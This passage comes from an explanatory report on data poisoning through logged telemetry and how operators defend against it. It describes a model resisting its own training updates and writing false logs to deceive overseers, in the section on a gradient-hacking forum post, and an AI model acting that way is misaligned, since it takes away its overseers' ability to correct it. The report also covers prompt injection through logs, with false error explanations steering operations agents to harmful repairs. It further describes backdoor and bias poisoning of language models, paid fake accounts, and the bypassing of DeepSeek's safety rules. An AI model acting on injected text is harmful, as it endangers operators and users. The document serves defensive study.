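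Shah had more success checking the commands an agent proposed, since dangerous commands tend to have recognisable patterns. Shah also recommends giving agents as few tools as possible and requiring a person to approve changes. The results may overstate the danger to real companies, whose agents often have narrower tools than the test agents did. Some of the models were already old when Shah tested them in April 2026, so current ones may do better.

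### False explanations for real errors

In *LogJack*, Shah placed the malicious text directly in the logs. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied attacks from outside the system on AI agents that manage a company's servers. These agents investigate alerts, find the cause and propose or make a repair. The simulated attacker had no account on the servers and no knowledge of the agent.

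The attacker sent requests that were bound to fail. The application logged each error along with part of the request, which gave a plausible but false explanation of the fault and proposed a harmful repair. One such repair was to downgrade a program to a version with a known security hole. The failed requests also triggered the alert that made the agent read the log.

The researchers tested this attack on three applications with two kinds of agent, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent settled on the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. The attack succeeded least often on a hotel-booking application, at 82%, mainly because that application logged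 only web addresses, whose encoding garbled the attacker's text.

The researchers tried ten standard prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, in the setting where their own attack worked best. All ten failed, and in about half the trials the agent recognised that someone was attacking the application. The false explanations worked better because they offered the agent an easy way to finish its task instead of asking it to abandon the task.

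Human approval may be weaker protection against this attack than it seems. Some agents supported the false diagnosis with real details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer would see a plausible repair backed by accurate facts that no outsider should know.

An agent without tools can also do damage. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as a security analyst that could only read logs and write judgements. When the attacker posed as an administrator in the logged text, the model classified 68% of malicious entries as harmless. When the text imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict, 96% of the model's summaries left out the attack or played it down. The study used artificial logs and only one model. If a company trained a security filter on such judgements, the model's errors would become false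 training labels.

### Removing the attacker's text

One defence is to mark which parts of a log came from outsiders and tell the model not to obey them. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend doing this for client-supplied fields, after shortening and escaping them, although their own prototype doesn't. Pandey and Bhujang tested a similar defence, which cut the average success rate of their attacks from 26.6% to 17.3%. Their best defence, which also limited the model's answers to fixed forms, cut it to 11.8%. These averages include two types of attack that rarely or never worked even without a defence, so the average success rate of the other types was higher.

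Pasquini and colleagues instead remove the text before the agent sees it. Their defence, AIOpsShield, relies on most log entries following a fixed pattern with a few variable parts. Before deploying the agent, the operator sends a unique marker string through every input the application accepts, then searches the logs for it. A language model writes a template for each type of entry that contains the marker and labels the fields an outsider can control.

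When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders. An unknown username might become "User#12". The same name always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still detect that one user failed to log in 50 times. Engineers can still read the original log.

The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded, while the agents did their normal work about as well as before. The researchers didn't report testing the defence against an attacker who knew about it and looked for gaps. The defence can miss an input that nobody tested or an entry with no regular structure. A language model can also write a faulty template, so the researchers suggest that a person check the templates. The defence doesn't cover other things the agent reads, such as a malicious tool.

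AIOpsShield can replace the words users typed with placeholders because an agent looking for a fault rarely needs the exact words. Training a chatbot on conversations requires those words, so replacing them would remove most of what the model is supposed to learn. The method can therefore protect an agent that manages the training system, but not the training data.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes changing how applications write logs. Each record has fixed fields, such as a service's old and new status, and the software that produces the records signs them in batches. Free text goes into a separate store, and the record contains only a reference to it. No prompt injection succeeded in 50 trials of each version of the system, but with so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. The signatures give no protection if an attacker controls the machine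 that writes the records, because that machine will sign false records too.

### From an agent's actions to a model's parameters

The studies of log-reading agents changed what the agents did, proposed or concluded. They didn't change any model's parameters. Each source of evidence covers only part of the code route:

| Evidence | How the attacker got in | What the attacker achieved | Effect on a model |
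|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell | Text in a log message | Full control of the machine | Depends on the machine's access |
| Hawkins | Stolen credentials | Write access to model storage | Code added to the model file |
| Shah | Planted log entries | Dangerous commands, all intercepted | None |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Failed requests from outside | Harmful repairs | None |

An agent that maintains training jobs could allow logged text to change a model's parameters. Such an agent would read the logs to find out why a job had failed, then remove bad records, change a setting or restart the job. If a malformed conversation caused an error and the error message quoted the conversation, the agent could read text written by an ordinary user. If it acted on a false explanation in that text, it might exclude an entire category of legitimate records or switch off a check, and the next training run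 would then produce different parameters. If the agent could also write to the model store, it could replace the model file directly.

An agent that can only read logs can't make these changes itself, though it could still mislead an engineer who can. Giving log readers and training jobs separate credentials therefore protects the parameters better than trying to recognise every malicious sentence.

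None of these works documents a public incident in which logged text led to a change in a model's parameters. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, many organisations don't track attacks that use the Log4j flaw, which is far better known. Noticing a changed model would also require comparing the deployed file with a trusted copy. The code route is plausible because researchers have demonstrated its parts separately, but no one has publicly demonstrated the whole route.

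### A model that attacks its own training

In theory, the attacker could be the model itself. *Gradient hacking via actual hacking*, a 2023 forum post, is about whether a model in training could influence its own updates by exploiting bugs in the training software. Gradient hacking usually means that a model with its own goals behaves in a way that steers its training, for instance to keep those goals. Most earlier discussions treated this as a mathematical problem, in which the model would have to work out how its outputs affect billions of parameters. The post points out that training also depends on ordinary software and computers, both of which have bugs.

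The post begins with a thought experiment in which alien scientists train a captive human to predict alien text, and operate on the human's brain after each mistake. One of them carelessly leaves the answers where the human can see them. The human copies the answers, making an occasional mistake to avoid suspicion, and avoids nearly all the surgery. The aliens conclude that their training has worked.

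A model that found the expected answers through a software leak could also use them to limit how much training changes its parameters. When its output already matches the answer, the loss and its gradient are close to zero. The model would need to know roughly what training does, but not how each parameter affects the result.

One commenter objected that simple training code like nanoGPT, the short teaching program the post used as its example, offers little to exploit. A model trained with it only multiplies and adds numbers, so it would need a bug that certain numbers trigger. The commenter considered the program "pretty safe" against this. A less likely danger was that someone might display the saved parameters in a vulnerable terminal program, but the model would need to precisely control hundreds of bytes of its own parameters.

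In reply, another participant pointed out that large training runs send the model's outputs, and perhaps its parameters, through complicated software that logs and analyses them. A model could try to exploit that software through the text it writes, without controlling its parameters. The first commenter agreed that a superhuman hacker could take over a log-processing machine this way if the software was insecure.

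Another objection was that a model able to do this could act more directly. Once it had taken over the computer, it could stop the training and write logs that falsely showed it continuing. The reply was that some models might be able to find a leak but not to take over a whole system unnoticed. Finding a leak might take only the skills of an ordinary programmer, while solving the mathematical version of the problem might be impossible.

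This reply is reasonable, but it argues only that the behaviour is possible. The post and its comments contain no experiment on a model in training. A model would need a reason to resist its updates, a flaw it could reach, and enough knowledge of the system to exploit that flaw. A model trained only to predict text might also have to do all this in a single calculation from input to output.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning have more opportunities to affect what they learn from than the models the post mainly discussed, because they can take many steps, see the results and run commands during training. They can do this without hacking a computer or exploiting a security flaw. When Composer wrote invalid tool calls, for example, Cursor's own selection rule discarded the examples in which Composer was likely to fail.

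## Checking records before they are used for training

An operator can keep an agent that reads logs away from the model by denying it credentials. But a training job has to learn from the records, so the operator must check them before training starts.

Checking a record's format and sender takes the least work. It takes more work to check how much data comes from one source, what a record contains and how it compares with other data.

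### The form of a record

A schema is a written description of what a record should look like. For a rated answer, it might require an account, an answer identifier, a time and a rating, and allow only two values for the rating. A range check rejects values that can't be true, such as a rating time earlier than the model's answer.

Google uses a system of this kind in production. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues report that hundreds of teams rely on it to check petabytes of data a day. They argue that errors in the input can cancel out any gain from better training methods. They mostly discuss accidental errors, and a common cause of these, according to *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), is a bug in the code that produces the data.

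Validators also raise false alarms, and engineers may start to ignore their alerts. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that improved the precision of alerts (the share that point to a real problem) by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier method at a large technology company.

These checks block an attacker's malformed records and impossible values, provided that the logger escapes text properly so that one entry can't be read as two. False records still pass if they have the right fields and permitted values, as each of the 20 fake clicks does in the click-rate example.

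A validator can also check a whole batch and raise an alarm if the share of clicks jumps. The fake clicks raise that share by 1.9 percentage points, from 5% to 6.9%. But two weeks without fake clicks, with 1,000 views each, would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch this attack would also go off falsely about three times a year.

### The sender, and repeated events

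Authentication establishes which account sent a record. The client can also sign the record by using a secret key to compute a short code from its contents. The collector checks the code, and the check fails if even one character changed on the way. *AI Product Security* (Isaac and Reno, 2023), a guide by two Ericsson employees, recommends verifying both the contributors and the authenticity of their messages before training.

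Signature checks stop outsiders from submitting events under someone else's name, and they reveal whether events were altered in transit. The owner of a client can still submit false events, because the signing key is on the owner's machine and an altered client can use it to sign anything.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) advise in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that only trusted users should be able to modify training data. The operator of a consumer chatbot can apply that rule to its staff but not to its customers, because they write the data. The paper also suggests keeping an audit trail of who contributed what. This suits logs better, because after an attack the operator can find the accounts responsible and exclude them or reduce their privileges.

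With replay protection, the collector accepts only one rating for each identifier the server has issued, so it rejects repeated copies of a genuine event. If identifiers expire, the list of used ones stays short, and an attacker cannot save up ratings and release them just before a training run. An attacker can still hold a new conversation for each rating, as the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* did.

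### Valid records and honest records

A record is valid if it has the right form, comes from the account it names, and reaches the collector unaltered and only once. It is honest if the person who made it reported what they saw or believed.

Suppose a customer with a genuine account asks the chat assistant when the library closes, and the assistant correctly answers five o'clock. The customer replies that the library now closes at nine, knowing this is false, and clicks thumbs down. The resulting record fits the schema, has a matching signature and carries an identifier the collector hasn't received before, so it passes all three checks even though it will teach the model something false.

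Operators can check validity almost perfectly because it depends on facts their own computers hold, such as which answers the model gave and which accounts exist. Honesty is harder to check because it depends on facts those computers don't hold, such as the library's opening hours and the customer's state of mind. The remaining checks therefore either make dishonesty harder or look for signs of it, and all of them are sometimes wrong.

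### Limits on each source

Suppose the 1,000 honest views of the advertisement came from 1,000 accounts, and the operator counts at most one event per account. If the attacker sends all 20 fake clicks from one account, only one counts, and the estimated click rate is 51/1,001, or 5.1%. If the attacker sends one click from each of 20 accounts, all 20 count, and the estimate returns to 70/1,020, or 6.9%.

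A strict limit also discards honest data, since a programmer who uses a coding assistant all day provides more useful training data than one who tries it once. Bursztein's alternative for spam reports is to give each additional report from the same user less weight, which would keep some of that data. If an account's total weight is the square root of its number of events, 20 clicks from one account count as about 4.5, and the estimate is 5.4%.

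WAPP's limit per network address and its minimum number of addresses rest on the same idea. For crowdsourced data, Isaac and Reno suggest the related measure of training on a randomly chosen part of a very large community. How much this helps depends on the attack. Training on a random tenth of the accounts leaves the attacker's expected share of the data unchanged, so fake clicks would move the estimate about as far as before. But it cuts the expected number of injected records to a tenth, and some backdoors need a roughly fixed number. If 100 accounts each contributed one injected record, about 10 would remain, well below the 50 to 90 that the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo needed. The operator would also lose about nine-tenths of the honest data.

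### What fake accounts cost

A limit per account is weaker the easier it is to open another account. Many services try to make this harder by sending a code to a phone number, but other businesses rent out numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, presents an index of the daily price of these rentals for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

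Prices vary greatly by country. According to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers built the index, the average price over the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The university attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also vary by platform. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives averages of $0.08 for Facebook, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp, where other users can see the phone number. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) quotes Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calling the costs "absolutely trivial".

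At the US price, the 20 accounts in the click-rate example would cost $5.20. Two hundred accounts, one for each poisoned example in the main experiments of *LLM Hypnosis*, would cost $52 with US numbers and $986 with Japanese ones.

These sums cover only the verification. The attacker also needs software to run the accounts, enough different network addresses, and activity that looks normal. Even so, complete services have been cheap. The website of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a NATO centre's finding that €10 could buy 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A fake comment therefore cost 50 times as much as a fake like. This suggests that written feedback was harder to fake than clicks, though language models have probably narrowed the gap.

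Stricter identity checks seem to raise the price of accounts without stopping their sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop offering TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name verification. The higher price still helps an operator, because damaging one small company's reputation may not be worth $1,000 to an attacker.

### Screening what a record says

A content screen checks the text of a record, using either a list of forbidden words or a language model as a judge. It is good at finding openly harmful text. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, for instance, a screening model flagged every hostile sequence of messages before the final request.

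It is much worse at finding a lie in ordinary language, because a false statement such as "the library closes at nine" doesn't look dangerous. A judge that reads logged text may also follow instructions hidden in it.

Screens can also miss harmful text. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. The text came from the public web rather than a log, but it still got into a major developer's training data.

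### Removing unusual records

Outlier removal discards the records that differ most from the rest. For text, a program usually converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then looks for records whose embeddings are far from the others.

Checking for unusual records stops crude poisoning, such as spam stuffed with 90,000 dictionary words. Isaac and Reno say that unusual records are more suspicious when they keep coming from the same few contributors, although the cause may still be a natural change in the data. But an attacker can make the records look ordinary. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *PORE* that fake users of a recommender system can adapt their ratings to match the statistical patterns of real users' ratings. An attacker with enough accounts can also submit so many similar records that they no longer look unusual.

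Discarding unusual records also reduces the influence of honest people whose records are unusual. Suppose a log has 10,000 records, of which 100 are from speakers of a minority dialect, and the operator discards the 500 strangest. If 80 of the dialect speakers' records are among them, that group has lost 80% of its data, although the operator sees a loss of only 5%. The next model will probably serve these speakers worse, though nobody intended it.

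In an experiment described below, a language model checked a dataset for hidden bias in favour of the United Kingdom. The answers it removed included one that comforted a grieving friend with "Oh, love, how dreadful" and another that listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party. The writer of that dataset really had been told to favour the UK, but the same filter would remove British customers' messages from an ordinary log.

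Unusual records can also be the most useful. For example, the first customer report that the library has changed its hours contradicts every earlier record. An operator can reduce the harm from filtering by sending unusual records to a human reviewer instead of deleting them, and by comparing removal rates across languages, regions and products. This comparison works only for groups the operator can identify.

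### Comparison with trusted data

Trusted data is data that the operator collected or verified independently of the log. The operator can compare new records with it directly, or train a candidate model on the new records and test the model on the trusted data.

*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes a flexible version of the direct comparison, in which the operator trains a classifier to tell older training records from recent live ones. The two sets are similar if the classifier does no better than guessing, and the live data is moving away from the training data if the classifier's success rises over time. The usual measure is the probability that the classifier ranks a random recent record above a random older one, which is 50% for guessing. In the click-rate example, where clicks are the only difference, it would be about 51%, so this test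 would miss the attack too.

According to the same work, reference data sampled at random from the training set may leave out important records, such as those from minority classes. If the operator refreshes the reference data every week, an attacker can shift it gradually, as Rubinstein and colleagues did with network traffic.

Many operators set aside part of the log for testing, but a bug or an attacker is likely to affect that part as well. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* warns that a model retrained on corrupted data can then pass its tests and fail in production. In the click-rate example, if the test records contain the same proportion of fake clicks, the clean model's average loss on them is about 1.3% higher than the poisoned model's, so an operator who always deployed the model with the lower loss would choose the poisoned one.

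Using independent trusted data avoids this error, but only for the subjects the data covers. For example, a trusted set with no question about the library won't reveal a false closing time.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on spotting the attacker

An operator can instead limit how much any one source can change the final answer, without deciding which sources are dishonest. The method has four steps:

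1. Assign each account to one of k groups, using a fixed formula that depends only on the account's identifier.
2. Train k separate models, one on each group's records.
3. Give each new input to all k models.
4. Return the answer with the most votes.

Suppose k is 100, and 80 models vote for one answer and 20 for another. A dishonest account affects only the model trained on its group, whether it contributed one record or 5,000. At worst, it moves that model's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. With n1 votes for the winner and n2 for the runner-up, r corrupted accounts can reduce the result to n1 − r against n2 + r. The winner keeps its lead as long as r is no more than

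⌊(n1 − n2 − 1)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 80 votes to 20, this is 29. With 29 corrupted accounts the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and with 30 it could be a tie.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved the original form of this guarantee, which counts records instead of accounts. They group records by applying a formula to each record's content, so an attacker who adds or removes one record changes one model. They subtract the 1 only if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up. Grouping by account adapts the method to logs, where one person may write thousands of records. The training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random numbers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the attacker has to poison training data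 to create them.

More models allow a higher guarantee, up to k/2, but each model learns from less data. The last column of the table shows how many records could be added or removed while the predictions for at least half of the test images stayed the same.

| Images | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Records withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
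| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

The method works well for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. For photographs, accuracy is poor even with 50 models, and adding more worsens both accuracy and the guarantee.

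Levine and Feizi get much better results when an attacker can falsify only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the images but uses only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 models, accuracy on the photographs is 89%, and half of the test images are still classified correctly despite 392 false labels. This method would suit thumbs-up ratings only if the text of logged conversations were trustworthy. An operator can't assume that, because users also choose the prompts and can steer the answers.

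Training needn't take more computation in total, because each record trains only one model. Most of the computation comes from using the models. A company can easily run 100 small spam filters on each message, but a chatbot would need 100 language models, each fine-tuned on about 1% of the data, to run for every word. Sharing one trusted base model and keeping only a small adapter for each group would save storage but not most of that computation. Two models also rarely produce identical sentences, so the models would have to vote on each next token or on a short list of options.

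Jia and colleagues apply a similar vote to recommender systems, and their guarantee does cover fake users. Their method, PORE, trains many small recommenders (100,000 by default), each on a random subset of users, and recommends the items that come up most often. The subsets overlap. PORE guarantees that at least r of the N items a person would have seen without an attack stay on the list, where r depends on the number of fake users. For a film dataset with 6,040 users, each subset has 500. With 5 fake users, about 65% of the subsets contain none of them, but with 20, only about 18% do. An attacker could still promote a product, because it could take one of the N − r places that the guarantee doesn't protect.

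Partition aggregation may be close to the best possible defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean records to learn, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a training set of N. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible result, provided it uses the most data-efficient training method. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, but it is consistent with rare subjects being the easiest to poison. If only one conversation in 10,000 mentions a software library, a model needs a very large log to learn about it, so n is large and N/n is small.

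The guarantee also depends on how hard it is for an attacker to obtain accounts. The vote of 80 to 20 withstands 29 corrupted accounts, but 30 US phone verifications cost $7.80.

### Is effective poisoning always detectable?

Two recent papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether an operator can find poisoned data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attack that works is also detectable. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that got past every filter tested, including some that were given a full description of it.

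Esfandiari and colleagues compare a model trained on clean data with one trained on suspect data. They use each model to measure how unusual each possible label would be for a given input. A label's p-value is the share of reference examples that are at least as unusual. For each model, the test keeps the labels whose p-value is above a threshold ε, and it flags the input if the two sets have no label in common.

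If neither dataset is poisoned, each model keeps the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the datasets are also independent, the chance that the models share no label is therefore at most

1 − (1 − ε)²

which is 9.75% when ε is 0.05. An effective attack, by the researchers' definition, makes the suspect model keep only the attacker's label, which the clean model has rejected. The models then share no label, which would rarely happen without poisoning.

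They tested this on the same photographs and traffic signs that Levine and Feizi used, with a small coloured patch as the backdoor's trigger. When the attacker had altered 0.1% of the photographs, the test missed 2.4% of images with the patch and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean ones. It also worked against a subtler attack called Witches' Brew, which makes tiny changes to several images so that the model misclassifies a different image. The researchers estimate their test would cut that attack's success rate from 35% to 3.5%.

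The test was weaker at very low poisoning rates, which matter most for logs. With 0.002% of the photographs altered, the attack worked 69% of the time and the test missed 48% of images with the patch. Even low error rates add up in a large log. If 1,000 of a million records were poisoned, the test, at its error rates for 0.1% poisoning, would catch 976, miss 24, and wrongly flag about 8,000 clean records.

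Logged data also breaks most of the theorem's assumptions. The operator needs a dataset known to be clean, and the labels must come from a limited set, which is true of clicks but not of a chatbot's answers. The theorem covers attackers who alter existing records but not those who add new ones. Logs grow all the time, which weakens the researchers' argument that a sudden increase in a dataset's size would arouse suspicion. The clean data must also be exchangeable, meaning that its order doesn't matter, but in a log it often does. When the library changes its hours, a model trained on older records and one trained on new records will disagree, just as they would after an attack. The test detects the disagreement but can't show which model is right.

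*Phantom Transfer* deals with free text. Draganov and colleagues told a "teacher" model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 ordinary prompts briefly. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a language model saw any sign of admiration. The remaining answers looked harmless; one, for example, was "59°" in reply to a temperature conversion. They then trained other models on these answers and asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite president, religion, country or leader.

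The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on answers from a Gemma-3 teacher. As a control, the researchers removed 10% of the records at random. The "informed judge" was a language model that was given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked. For the last column, another model reworded every answer before training.

| Target | Poison the informed judge caught | After random removal | After informed judge | After rewording |
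|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The filters caught all or nearly all of the poison in several older attacks, but against this one, a judge without inside information flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned records and 7.8% of the clean ones. Removing the records it flagged would therefore have increased the proportion of poison. Four kinds of outlier removal also failed. A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison came closest to working. It eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the other three, and no real defender would have such examples.

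These results are strong evidence against relying on filters that inspect text, but the attack requires more control over the training data than an ordinary chatbot user has. The main experiments used 52,000 records, all of them poisoned. Success depended on the share of poisoned records rather than the number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Even the version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned records out of 50,000. The attacker also wrote every poisoned answer, which a user who can only send prompts and ratings can't do.

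The attack fits data logging better if the deployed model is the teacher, because that model writes all the answers in its own log. If somebody had secretly told it to favour one company, nearly every record would come from a biased model. Removing the instruction and deleting every mention of the company might not keep the bias out of the next model. An insider with access to the chatbot's standing instructions could do this without editing the log. Nobody has tested the attack on logged conversations, which are longer and more varied than the brief answers in the experiment. Draganov and colleagues also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

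The two works can be reconciled because Esfandiari and colleagues look for poison by its effect on a trained model, while most of the filters in *Phantom Transfer* examine the records before training. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the trained models directly, a judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the standard attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining several defences, including records of where data came from and audits of the trained model. An operator can therefore use checks on records to remove low-effort attacks, but still needs time to test a candidate model before anyone depends on it.

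## Separating training from telemetry and undoing a bad update

Some false records will pass every check, so an operator also has to decide how directly the log may affect the model and how to recover after a bad update.

### How far to keep the log from the model

Operators have roughly four options, which differ in what an attacker can still affect.

| Policy | What an attacker can still affect | Main cost |
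|---|---|---|
| No training on telemetry | Model files, if the code route is open | The operator loses free labels from real use |
| Telemetry only finds problems, and trusted people write the training examples | Which problems those people work on | Staff time for every example |
| Reviewed export in batches | Examples that look normal to a reviewer | Review time, and older data |
| Automatic training | Anything that passes the automatic checks | Little labour, but more to clean up after an attack |

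An operator can use what customers report without training on telemetry. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in the software-security foundation's widely used list of risks, recommends keeping user-supplied information in a vector database, which software searches by meaning. The operator can then correct or delete a false entry without retraining the model. OWASP's *Development-time threats* adds that such a store influences the model's behaviour much as training data does, so it needs the same protection.

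Writing training examples from scratch keeps the attacker's words out of training. If 40 customers complain about the library's hours, an employee looks up the hours on its website and writes a new question and answer. An attacker can waste the employee's time with invented complaints but can't choose the answer. This protection is lost if busy staff copy the customer's text or have a language model reword it. Writing 10,000 examples at ten minutes each also takes about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

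Reading only a sample of the real records takes less work, but a small sample will usually miss a small attack. If 200 of a million records are injected and someone reads 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one injected record is 18%. Reading 15,000 raises the chance to 95%, but the reviewer still has to recognise the record as false.

Automatic training, as in Cursor's five-hour cycle, has no such step. Training this way is easiest to justify for matters of taste, such as how often a code editor should interrupt. For facts and security settings, a model that learns even one false thing can do real harm, so it is probably worth paying people to write the training examples.

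### A reference design

An operator who trains on logged records can still keep the logging and training systems apart. The design below combines recommendations from OWASP and from *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Some details follow from the attacks described earlier.

1. Keep raw logs, held records, training snapshots and model files in four separate stores, each with its own credentials. Put logging and training on separate networks.
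2. Give programs that process logs, including AI agents, no write access to model files, training data or job settings.
3. Export records in one direction only, from the logs towards training.
4. Hold exported records for a fixed period before any job can use them.
5. Copy the selected records into a snapshot that nobody can change, and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
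6. For each checkpoint, record the snapshot, the training code, the settings and the checkpoint that training started from.
7. Sign the finished checkpoint, and let the deployment system accept only signed ones.

OWASP recommends separate areas for data engineering, training and operation. A separate training area lets the operator test there for poisoning that happened earlier. Continuous training weakens this separation because part of the training data sits in the live system.

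Denying log processors write access removes a condition that the code route requires. The export program is then the best remaining target because it is the only program that handles both logs and training data. It should therefore only read approved records and write them as plain data rather than pickle files, and it should accept no commands from the logging side.

The holding period resembles a defence proposed for Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month at known times, so a vandal can edit a page just before it is copied and the copy will include the edit before anyone corrects it. According to the NSA, an industry analysis found that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It recommends copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for people to review them.

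Wikipedia has volunteers who correct bad edits, but a private log doesn't, so waiting helps only if the operator learns something in the meantime, such as late test results or the discovery that an account is fake. Suppose the operator finds and closes 5% of the remaining fake accounts each day and deletes their held records. After 14 days, 49% of the accounts remain. An attacker who wants 200 to remain must open about 410, which raises the cost of US phone verification from $52 to $107. The 5% rate is invented, but the example shows that a holding period with weak detection adds little to an attacker's costs.

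The NSA recommends a signed, append-only database for snapshots. Whoever changes a record adds a new signed entry instead of overwriting the old one. The training job verifies the database's certificate before reading any data. If the check fails, the operator aborts the run and audits the database.

Provenance records have to include the starting checkpoint because each update builds on earlier parameters. Training on a clean data snapshot can still produce a poisoned checkpoint if the starting checkpoint was poisoned. Records alone don't block a poisoned checkpoint. A bill of materials lists the data and components behind a model, but OWASP says "it blocks nothing" until an organisation builds a check that uses it.

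Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints to stop an attacker from swapping in a model trained elsewhere. The signature should cover the parameters as well as the configuration files, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and code that the model needs to run. An insider with the signing key could still sign a bad checkpoint. OWASP advises having different people write, review and deploy changes to the data and settings that shape an agent's behaviour, which would make this harder for an insider acting alone.

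### One false record's path through the design

Suppose an attacker opens an account, asks the assistant about the library and falsely replies that the library now closes at nine. The record is valid, so the collector accepts it and the raw store keeps it.

If the reply also contains a hidden command, an agent reading the log might obey it. The agent has no credentials for the model or the training job, so the command should not be able to change either one. It could if an engineer had lent the agent a personal access token to fix an urgent fault.

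The export program copies the reply into the holding store as ordinary text. During the next two weeks, the operator may close the account for fraud, or other customers may confirm that the library closes at five. Either should stop the record if someone has written software to remove held records in these cases. If nobody else asks about that branch and the account shows no unusual activity, the record goes through.

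A reviewer could stop the false statement by checking the library's website, but one who only looks for offensive or strange text will probably approve it. The snapshot then preserves the false statement exactly, because a hash shows that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed, not that the record is true.

After training, a test question about this library could reveal the false answer. Without one, the checkpoint will probably pass. When a customer later complains, the design still lets the operator find the record, the account that sent it, that account's other records and every checkpoint trained on them.

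### Testing a new checkpoint

*MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends comparing each new model with earlier versions on the same test data and checking for specific areas where it got worse. An overall score can hide these declines. Suppose a model answers 90% of 10,000 test questions correctly, and poisoning makes it fail ten more. Its score falls by 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the change of about 0.3 points that would typically come from choosing a different 10,000 questions.

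Comparing the answers one by one reveals the ten failures, but they are mixed in with every other answer the update changed. If an ordinary update changes 200 answers, someone has to read 210 to find the ten.

Attackers can also choose inputs that no test contains. OWASP imagines an attacker who labels pictures of houses as fighter planes so that an autonomous missile will attack houses. A good test set might expose this. But if the attacker mislabels only houses with white crosses on their doors, the test set probably contains no such house, and the attacker can later paint a cross on a real door. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor with two triggers, such as signs of an American codebase together with a particular company's name. The developer's tests might contain signs of an American codebase but not the company's name.

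NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, likewise notes that standard performance measures usually reveal poisoning that damages a model broadly, but calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". It also cites a proof that some attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs are impossible to defend against.

Some methods look for backdoors in the model itself, for example by trying to reconstruct a trigger or by training a second model to recognise backdoored ones. NIST notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and that training the second model requires training thousands of others first. It also cites research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, a model that behaves differently when a certain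 name appears in its input might have a backdoor, or might have learned something true about that person.

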